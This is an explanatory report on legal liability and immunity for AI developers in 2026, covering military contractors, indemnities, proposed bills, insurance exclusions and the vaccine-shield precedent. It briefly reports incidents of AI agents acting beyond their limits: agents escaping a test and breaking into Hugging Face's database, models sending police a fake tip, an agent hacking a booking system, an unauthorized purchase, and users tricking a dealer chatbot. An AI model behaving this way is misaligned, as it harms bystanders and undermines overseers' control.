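Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that two other justices joined, warned that trials like this would put the military's judgments before juries. Fluor had said it would blame the military for the bombing, so it might demand sensitive documents and question commanders about why they had let Nayeb onto the base. A targeting model would raise the same problem, because its supplier would want to ask why the commander trusted it in the snow.

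Suppose the supplier's engineers had installed an update in the war zone without the Army approval that the contract required, and the update caused the mistakes. Courts that followed the old rule would probably have dismissed the driver's claim, but it can now go ahead. If an officer had ordered the update despite the engineers' warnings, the supplier would still have a good defense. The hardest disputes will probably concern loosely worded contracts. If a contract told the supplier to "maintain and improve" the model, the supplier would argue that the Army had authorized the update, and the driver would argue that the Army had never considered it.

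The supplier would also argue that the commander, not the company, decided to fire. The Court left room for this argument by assuming, without deciding, that federal law may block claims that challenge the military's own decisions in battle. The driver could answer that his claim challenges the model's design, not the order to strike. That answer would be stronger if the weapon fired without a person's approval, although the supplier could then point to the Army's decision to use it that way.

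The ruling may make military work more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing. The Supreme Court predicted in *Boyle* that contractors would respond to liability this way. The risk of liability also gives them a reason to ask the government for an indemnity.

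### Indemnities for unusually hazardous work

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defense agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. The terms appear in *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The government covers claims by outsiders over death, injury and property damage, and damage to the contractor's own property. It pays only what insurance and other sources do not, and the contractor always pays its own deductible.

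Suppose the targeting model's supplier had insurance that paid up to $50 million after a $1 million deductible, and courts awarded injured people $300 million. The supplier would pay $1 million, its insurer $50 million and the government $249 million. As with other indemnities, injured people can still sue and collect.

The clause is generous to companies that behave badly. If a senior manager commits willful misconduct, the company loses its indemnity for the government's claims against it and for damage to its own property, but the government still covers the claims of injured outsiders. Under the PREP Act, by contrast, only willful misconduct exposes a company to lawsuits. Continued coverage makes sense for injured people, who might otherwise be left suing a bankrupt company, but it removes much of the financial reason for a supplier's managers to be honest about a dangerous model.

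The government can control this risk when it grants the indemnity. *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, another part of the Regulation, requires a contractor to define the risk to be covered, explain how it would be exposed and list its insurance. Officials then have to state that the indemnity would help national defense, that liability could exceed the insurance reasonably available, and that the contractor is meeting the government's safety requirements. A senior official has to approve the request in writing. Later, the agency head must find that each payment is "just and reasonable".

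These steps are slower than a PREP Act declaration, but they require officials to ask about safety before they offer protection. They would be awkward to apply to AI because the supplier of a targeting model may not know which mistakes to list in advance, whereas an explosives manufacturer can describe an explosion. A broad phrase such as "misidentification of targets" would cover careless errors as well as the snow errors. It is not publicly known whether any contract for an AI targeting system includes the clause.

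PolicyRisk's *Research and Development Contracts* summarizes a separate statute that lets the military services indemnify research contractors on similar terms if the service's secretary approves. The statute would suit a supplier still developing a prototype model for the Army.

### Companies that the government compels

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody is liable for damages for any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid.

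The simplest case is a late delivery. If an AI company is late in providing computing capacity to a hospital because the government has claimed it first, the hospital cannot collect damages for the delay. Injuries caused by the product itself are a harder case. The company would argue that it supplied the model only because it had to, while an injured person would argue that the harm came from a bad design rather than from the company's obeying the order.

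The provision also does not require the government to reimburse companies for lawsuits. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam, asked the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled against them, explaining that the provision gives companies only a defense in court.

In 2026 the government nearly relied on the Act to use a commercial AI model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic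 to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to use the Act to compel access to the software if the company did not accept the government's terms by that Friday. Some experts told the AP that using the Act this way would be unprecedented.

An analysis in Lawfare argued that the Act's reach depended "entirely on what the government is demanding". An order to supply the existing model on the Pentagon's terms would raise different legal questions from an order to build a new version without the company's restrictions. If the Pentagon had issued an order, even an invalid one, Anthropic could have argued that it was immune from liability for harm resulting from its compliance. A company that accepted the same terms voluntarily could not have made that argument and would have had to rely on *Boyle*, *Hencely* or an indemnity.

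On February 27 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of carrying out the threat. The label restricts the use of a company's products in military work. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Neither ruling settled whether the Defense Production Act can force an AI company to supply its model.

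Limits on use can also help a supplier defend an injury case. A supplier that has told the Army not to let its model fire without human approval has given a warning, which helps it under *Boyle*. If the Army ignores the limit, the supplier can also blame the resulting harm on the Army's decision. A contract for "any lawful use" gives the supplier less support for either argument. Lawfare reports that Hegseth ordered that wording for all the department's AI contracts.

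### Foreign civilians

Foreigners had one more route into American courts until recently. The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, lets them bring certain claims over violations of international law. In 2008, former detainees at Abu Ghraib, a prison that American forces ran in Iraq, used it to sue CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators. Just Security reports that after 16 years and five appeals, a jury awarded three of them $14 million each in 2024, and that an appeals court upheld the verdict on March 12, 2026.

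In June the Supreme Court ruled in a different case, *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, that the statute does not support modern human rights claims, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* explains. On August 28 the appeals court threw out the $42 million verdict the detainees had won at trial against a private contractor, and they received nothing from the company.

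Under *Hencely*, the bus passengers' families may be able to sue the AI supplier for ordinary negligence, since the ruling's reasoning does not depend on the victim being American. The families would have to find a lawyer abroad and show that the supplier had departed from what the Army ordered or authorized. The model's records would probably be classified, and the government can keep military secrets out of a trial. A court might also apply the law of the country where the strike happened.

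The supplier's indemnity would help the families of the people on the bus only if they first won a judgment or a settlement. A separate law lets the military settle foreigners' claims for damage it causes outside combat, such as in a road accident. The military can also pay civilians whom its operations harm, but it decides whether to pay and how much. If it chose not to, the families would bear the whole loss.

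## What liability protection are AI companies being offered or refused in 2026?

Some American bills would protect AI companies from lawsuits, usually in return for publishing safety information or passing an outside check, but none appears to have become law. These protections would apply at all times, and no American proposal would grant protection because of a declared emergency. The Trump administration has refused to exempt AI labs from liability, although it wants regulators to be more lenient with companies that report cyber incidents. Several other bills would make it easier to sue developers.

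| Proposal | Tied to a declared emergency? | What it would protect against | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | No | Suits against a developer over errors made while a professional serves a client | Published documentation, kept up to date |
| SB 813 (California, 2025) | No | Injury and property damage claims, at least in part | A certificate from a private body |
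| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | No | Claims over mass casualties or very large property damage | Published safety reports, and no intent or recklessness |
| White House framework for Congress (March 2026) | No | Responsibility for other people's misuse of a model | No stated condition |
| Relief for reporting cyber incidents (November and December 2026) | No, though officials cite the rise in AI attacks | Action by federal regulators | A voluntary report, and repair of the flaw |

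### Immunity for developers who disclose

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), in June 2025. The bill would make the developer of an AI product immune from civil liability for errors the product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and a model specification covering the instructions that shape how the system behaves. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the known ways the product fails. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

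In the invented triage case, the nurse would probably count as a learned professional. If the developer had disclosed that it tested the tool on a few thousand old records, none from patients with the new disease, it would have met the bill's condition. The dead woman's family could not then sue the developer for testing so little, though they could still sue the hospital. The bill would protect developers that disclose thin testing without requiring them to test more. Some hospitals would read the model card and refuse to buy the tool, but one with forty people in the waiting room might buy it anyway.

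The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and plaintiffs could still bring state-law claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. They would therefore have much broader grounds to sue than under the PREP Act, which protects even reckless conduct.

The bill's deadline for updates suits ordinary times better than a crisis. A developer that releases a new version, or discovers a serious new kind of failure, would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. A hospital network using the triage tool on 500 patients a day would use it on 15,000 before the developer had to disclose the failure. A patient hurt in that month would have to show that the developer was reckless in not disclosing the failure.

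Outside hospitals, the RISE Act would cover few of the systems that people might want in an emergency. It applies to AI that professionals use to serve clients, so it would not cover a chatbot that a man with chest pain asks whether to go to the hospital, or a system that a county uses to send flood warnings. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

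### State bills on certified models and catastrophic harm

California's SB 813, which stalled in the legislature in 2025, would have tied liability protection to outside certification rather than disclosure. The state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have some reason to be lenient, so much would have depended on how closely the state supervised them. A certificate issued before a pandemic would also be weak evidence that a model works on patients with a new disease.

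In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", roughly the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have been protected only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety reports. OpenAI backed the bill, as Tolomia reported, while Anthropic opposed it.

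The Illinois bill's threshold would, oddly, have protected a developer from ordinary lawsuits if its carelessness injured 400 people but not if it injured 40. The Price-Anderson Act kept money available for people hurt in a nuclear accident, but the Illinois bill seems to have offered no equivalent.

SB 3444 also differed from an emergency shield such as the PREP Act, which protects products that people use to respond to a disaster. SB 3444 covered AI that causes a disaster, for example by helping someone make a weapon. A legislator could reasonably support either kind of protection and oppose the other.

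### What the Treasury secretary refused

In March 2026, according to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House's framework for AI legislation advised Congress not to hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and to avoid open-ended liability rules that could generate excessive lawsuits.

By September the administration was taking a harder public line. On September 15 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that safety was best guaranteed by making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at up to 10 percent. On CNBC, days after his testimony, Bessent objected to labs giving such warnings while asking the government to relieve them of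 liability. He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for an incident in which its agents escaped a test and broke into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pringle reports that Bessent thought worried labs could slow down whenever they liked.

The companies do not seem to have asked for what Bessent refused. Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, discussed Bessent's testimony alongside an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published. The essay urged labs to slow down and suggested they would need the government's help to make safety standards binding. The legal relief Amodei sought was a narrow antitrust waiver, so that rival labs could hold safety talks without breaking competition law, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,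 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

An antitrust waiver would block claims that companies had colluded, but not claims that a lab's model had injured someone. The labs did have reason to fear antitrust claims. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Bessent's suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill that spring, but it fit Anthropic poorly because Anthropic had opposed the bill.

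Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their argument depends on whether existing law can hold a lab liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do things that would make a person a criminal, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

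Other legal scholars see more room for claims. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful, so injured people would have to prove careless testing, release or monitoring. He still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the software. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the event itself is good evidence of fault. A triage tool's mistakes are less obvious, because patients sometimes die even when a careful doctor sends them home.

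### Relief for companies that report incidents

The administration changed how it handled security incidents within a few weeks. On October 9 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate delay. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

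The task force met again on Thursday, November 12. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) gives a similar account. The claim that officials also offered legal relief at this meeting rests on a weaker source, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a news page run by the software company Emergent. It says officials advised agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, because the existing approach discouraged companies from sharing information. In this account, the relief is for AI companies that report their own incidents, whereas the Reuters account concerns the targets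 of attacks. It also dates the advice to November 14, a Saturday, but refers to a Thursday meeting, so November 12 is more likely.

A White House memo dated December 7 is better documented. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that agencies are to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are expected to review their rules and propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the flaws they report. In this account, the 12 months are a deadline for agencies, not a period in which companies are safe from enforcement. No company seems to have gained protection from the memo yet.

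Any relief the agencies grant can cover only powers they hold, so an injured person could still sue for negligence under state law, as with the FDA's enforcement discretion. Blocking such suits generally takes a statute such as the PREP Act or a court ruling like *Boyle*.

If the hospital whose AI defense tool disconnected a patient's bedside monitor reported the accident to a federal agency the same day, the agency might decide not to penalize it. The patient's family could still sue the hospital and the developer. State officials could also act, since federal agencies do not control them. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

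A report could help the family if it identified the cause of the accident and their lawyers obtained it. A company that fears private lawsuits more than fines may therefore stay silent despite the relief. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would not change that, because it bars suits over sharing information, and the family would be suing over the death.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

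Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle for the whole country a question on which American courts disagree. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for suing a developer:

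- negligent design
- negligent failure to warn
- breach of an express warranty
- strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous

The defense lawyers' blog objects that Congress would be relying on findings about harm from chatbots before any court had held a company liable for it.

The AI LEAD Act would also shift liability from the organizations that deploy AI to its developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. In the triage case, the hospital would probably be dismissed unless it had altered the tool, and the family would pursue the developer.

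Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make developers strictly liable for their AI agents, so a company that had run every sensible test would still owe damages for an error nobody had foreseen. The company can insure against such losses more easily than the victim can. But strict liability would also give it a stronger reason to withhold an agent it had not had time to test, which is the problem that emergency shields are supposed to solve.

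Another of Hawley's bills, with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The penalties could be criminal as well as civil and could reach the operators of AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The White House framework that warned against open-ended liability appeared the same month.

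Two other proposals would create duties without clearly helping injured people. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it is unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of this duty of care or only the government could enforce it. The bill would also override state AI laws, and whether that affected state injury claims would depend on its wording. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan prepared in June with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, relies on civil penalties and court orders (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions*). Civil penalties normally go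 to the government, not to the people harmed.

Some proposals would also restrict the protection that developers arrange for themselves. A developer with a strong bargaining position can refuse to supply a hospital unless the hospital agrees to cover any damages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations". A model bill published in July by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would void business contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to others. It would also stop a company from arguing in its defense that a model "acted on its own". If Congress adopted rules like these, a developer asked to supply an untested system in a crisis could no longer get protection from the customer and would have more reason to seek it from the government.

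Existing emergency law would limit the effect of some of these bills. The PREP Act bars claims under federal as well as state law, so a family probably could not use the AI LEAD Act to sue over FDA-cleared triage software during a declared pandemic unless Congress wrote an exception. Developers of flood-warning systems have no comparable shield and would face the new claims in full. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the AI LEAD Act would apply to every suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A company that supplied a warning system for this winter's floods could therefore be sued under rules that did not exist when it decided to supply it.

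## How well does the vaccine precedent fit AI?

The case for shielding emergency vaccines from liability applies only partly to AI. Some AI systems would bring public benefits that their developers could not charge for, and in 2026 insurers began excluding AI from ordinary business policies. But there is little evidence that fear of lawsuits has kept AI out of past emergencies, and most AI has neither a regulator like the FDA nor a compensation fund. Other differences between AI and vaccines mostly weaken the case for immunity, although developers can withdraw faulty software far more easily than doctors can undo an injection.

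### The argument from precedent

The case for protecting vaccine makers in an emergency rests on five premises:

1. The product has large public benefits that the supplier does not capture.
2. Fear of lawsuits delays supply.
3. The supplier cannot buy enough insurance.
4. A regulator checks the product before people use it.
5. Injured people receive compensation from another source.

Public benefit, delay and a lack of insurance are reasons to protect suppliers from lawsuits. A regulator and a compensation fund take the place of lawsuits by making companies careful and paying the people they hurt. Compensation for emergency vaccines falls short, since the US fund has approved about 2 percent of the claims it has decided.

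*Removing Torts* (Grey, 2025) proposes a similar test for any industry that asks for immunity. Legislatures would start with a presumption against immunity, then examine the public interest, the real threat from lawsuits, the effect on safety and compensation, and whether a narrower shield would be enough.

### Public benefits

A flu vaccine protects people who never receive it, because vaccinated people infect fewer others. The manufacturer cannot charge those people. If it had to pay for every injury, it might stop selling a vaccine that does far more good than harm. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the same problem is especially serious for general-purpose AI models, which are likely to benefit many people who never pay for them.

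Suppose a flood-warning system would save a county $10 million and earn its developer $1 million after costs. Even a well-tested system sometimes fails, and the developer expects to owe $2 million if it is liable for every failure. The developer would refuse to supply the system, and the public would lose a net benefit of $8 million.

This example is a stronger argument against strict liability than for immunity. Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes no damages, so it could supply the system and would still have a reason to test it. Ramakrishnan uses this point to defend negligence law, but concedes that careful developers can still lose money to legal fees and mistaken verdicts.

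The county could also pay more. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as the law does with people who use dynamite or keep a tiger. Weil has argued elsewhere that governments should subsidize useful AI instead of relaxing liability. With an extra $1.5 million from the county, the flood-warning developer would make a $500,000 profit and would still save money by preventing failures.

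Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could calculate the right subsidy for a model with so many uses, and that a subsidized developer would still make its chatbot refuse useful questions, such as those about safe medicine doses, if the answers could lead to lawsuits. These arguments are persuasive for a public chatbot but much less so for a system that one government buys for one purpose.

### Fear of lawsuits

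No study appears to have measured whether fear of lawsuits delayed the use of AI in an emergency. Hospitals and others used at least 66 AI tools against COVID-19 without a liability shield written for AI, which suggests that fear of lawsuits was not the main obstacle then.

Industries have overestimated the threat of lawsuits before. Grey recounts that business groups warned in 2020 of a wave of lawsuits from customers and employees who caught COVID-19. Very few people sued, and those who did had trouble proving where they had caught the virus. Businesses in states that protected them from liability did not recover noticeably better than businesses elsewhere. Some scholars also wanted immunity for makers of self-driving cars, but Grey concludes that technical problems were more likely than liability to have held the cars back.

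The evidence that lawsuits hold back supply comes from other products, such as childhood vaccines and DuPont's implant materials. A large AI developer resembles DuPont in that an emergency tool for hospitals would add little to its revenue and could bring expensive lawsuits.

So far the large AI developers have not retreated as DuPont did. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits that accuse OpenAI's ChatGPT of contributing to deaths, mental distress and other harm, yet OpenAI launched a health version after the first of them. Anthropic gave a powerful model to organizations that run critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely, so they could find and fix security flaws first. It staged the release mainly because of misuse, and no new liability law prompted the decision. Developers also disagree about whether they need protection. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, backed opposing bills in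 Illinois (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

Fear of lawsuits may affect how a model answers more than whether a company releases it. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models contrasts the help of a knowledgeable friend with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". People could die if a chatbot refused to discuss drug doses during a pandemic. The guidance suggests that developers recognize this danger and can avoid it without legal immunity.

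A shield could even slow adoption if it made people trust AI less. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, quotes campaign groups who argue that holding companies accountable encourages people to adopt new technology. The groups offer no data, but the 2003 smallpox campaign gives their argument some support, because many health workers refused a vaccine whose makers had immunity.

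### Insurance

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. These policies traditionally did not mention AI, so after an accident involving AI, insurers and customers had to argue about whether the policy covered it. In late 2025 several insurers, including AIG and W.R. Berkley, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI.

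Verisk, which writes policy wording that many insurers use, followed with standard exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. A narrower one applies to a company's products and completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

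By April, AIG, W.R. Berkley, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year, though this does not show how many customers lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) says that no admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a replacement. By November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Those policies cover mistakes in professional services and may matter more to a hospital.

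Some insurance cover for AI remains. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risks, says they are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in the gap in cover, but the filings are consistent with this claim.

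The insurance problem is less extreme than in 1976, when insurers would not cover the swine flu vaccine on any terms. The standard exclusions are optional and apply only to generative AI, so they would include a chatbot that writes discharge instructions but might not include a triage tool that calculates a risk score. They affect businesses that use AI as well as its developers. A hospital might find its chatbot uninsured during a pandemic, so missing insurance is a reason to protect hospitals as well as AI companies.

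Insurers worry most about one error that affects many customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could cover a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one developer's mistake. A government can take on that kind of risk without blocking lawsuits, as the United States did for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers of the most advanced AI would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Grey notes that critics of the nuclear law say it let reactor operators buy too little insurance and left taxpayers with most of the cost of a major accident. But injured people could still sue and collect under that law.

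### Safety checks

The FDA demanded strong evidence for the COVID-19 vaccines even though their makers had immunity. The agency also reviews some medical AI. Outside medicine, American developers generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of foundation models (the general models behind modern chatbots) "anemic" and expects injury law to be the main form of regulation until that changes. If Congress gave immunity to the developer of a chatbot or a flood-warning system, it would remove the main legal check on the system's safety.

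Several writers therefore want to expand liability for AI. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury that AI causes, even if they were careful, because they can prevent those injuries most cheaply. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes, arguing that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

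But lawsuits are an imperfect check. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that expects to be sued has less reason to investigate its model's dangers, because plaintiffs could use its findings. A developer that already owes more than it can pay may take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Supporters of a shield could use both points. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers the idea that a developer with immunity might let auditors examine its models more freely. But Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough for this. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to prevent such purchases. Ramakrishnan would instead require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision, and would also keep lawsuits.

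The best liability rule may also vary between products. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that it can range from no liability to strict liability, depending partly on what the records show about who contributed to an injury. Developers can influence those records through how they design their products. For example, a triage tool might log its advice in a way that makes the nurse look responsible.

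### Compensation

No general fund pays people injured by AI, but scholars have proposed several based on the US program for routine vaccines. Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* proposes one for medical AI, because a patient who cannot show that someone breached a duty has no claim, however serious the injury. Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025) proposes a state-backed fund for people hurt in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new technology under supervision with temporary legal exemptions. An emergency authorization creates a similar situation on a larger scale.

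Such a fund would be hard to finance because nobody knows how many claims to expect. The vaccine program collects 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, and it can judge from decades of claims whether that is enough. A fund that paid $200,000 for each serious injury from a triage tool would need $2 per patient if the tool injured one patient in 100,000, but $200 if it injured one in 1,000. Haykel adds that AI can cause many kinds of harm, from lost money to physical injury, and suggests starting with narrow uses and a national system for reporting incidents. A fund for a single emergency tool would be easier to design than one for all AI, although it would still be hard to prove that the tool caused an injury.

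A state that grants immunity without a substitute remedy also runs a legal risk. According to Grey, an Arizona appeals court ruled in 2023 that the state's pandemic shield for health care providers violated the state constitution by barring ordinary negligence claims. About forty state constitutions protect a right to seek a remedy in court. Congress could avoid that obstacle, because federal law overrides state constitutions.

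### A general product that keeps changing

Regulators authorize a specific vaccine, dose and disease, but a chatbot's developer often changes the underlying model, and people can ask it about anything. Tests from March may reveal little about the version hospitals use in June. Ramakrishnan adds that general models are harder to insure because their developers cannot foresee all the ways people will misuse or modify them. If a university carelessly adapted a general model to diagnose rare diseases, the original developer could do little to prevent the resulting mistakes.

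Vaccines change too. In August 2022 the FDA authorized updated COVID-19 boosters before the companies had results from people who had received the exact formulas. It relied partly on experience with closely related vaccines, but retraining a large model can have less predictable effects than updating a vaccine. Some AI tools are as narrow as a vaccine, such as the armband that screened people for signs of COVID-19. The objection is therefore much stronger against a shield for general models than one for narrow tools.

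### Harm to bystanders

A vaccine's risks fall mostly on the recipient, who usually agrees to the injection and gains protection from it. AI can injure people who never chose to use it. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In a flood, residents could drown because an AI warning system they had never heard of failed.

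Haykel describes a partial solution in which customers who chose the AI system would give up their right to sue, while bystanders would keep it. This would work for the flood but not for a hospital, where patients are neither the developer's customers nor bystanders, and may not know that the hospital uses an AI system.

Vaccines can sometimes put bystanders at risk too, since the live virus in the smallpox vaccine can spread to other people. Bystanders can also benefit from AI, as residents do when it gives a correct flood warning. But people who had no chance to refuse a risk have a stronger claim to compensation if it harms them, and a liability shield for AI would often affect such people.

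### One error in many places

Suppose 100 hospitals each use the same triage tool on 500 patients a day. If an update makes the tool wrongly send home one patient in 1,000, it will make 50 dangerous mistakes a day across the hospitals. Every hospital will have the same fault, whereas different tools or doctors would make different mistakes.

Vaccines can also injure people in many places, but clinics give the doses over weeks or months, so regulators have time to notice a pattern of injuries, as they did with Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine.

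This difference supports both sides. Injuries on that scale could exceed what insurers will cover, which strengthens the case for government help. They also make careful testing more valuable, which strengthens the case for lawsuits. But if the damages would bankrupt the developer, the threat of lawsuits is a much weaker incentive to test, and testing before release matters more than any liability rule.

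### Withdrawing faulty software

One clear advantage of software over vaccines is that its operator can change it or shut it off after release, while nobody can remove a vaccine from a person's body. In December 2021 Amazon's Alexa assistant suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a phone charger, and Amazon quickly released an update to block similar answers. Two years later a Chevrolet dealership disabled its chatbot after users tricked it into agreeing to sell a $70,000 vehicle for $1.

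In an emergency, officials could accept weaker evidence for software than for a vaccine if they could stop the software quickly. A triage tool that made 50 mistakes a day would affect 50 patients if hospitals stopped using it after one day, and 1,500 if they took 30 days.

But a faulty tool can be withdrawn quickly only if someone notices the problem. A mother overheard Alexa's suggestion, and the dealership's users publicized the chatbot's offers, but a hospital that sends a patient home may never learn that the patient died. Developers also cannot recall models that users have downloaded, and a hospital that has reorganized its emergency department around a tool may struggle without it. Quick withdrawal is a good reason to allow a tool early but a weaker reason to grant immunity, because lawsuits give developers an incentive to keep looking for faults.

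### Developers that helped cause the emergency

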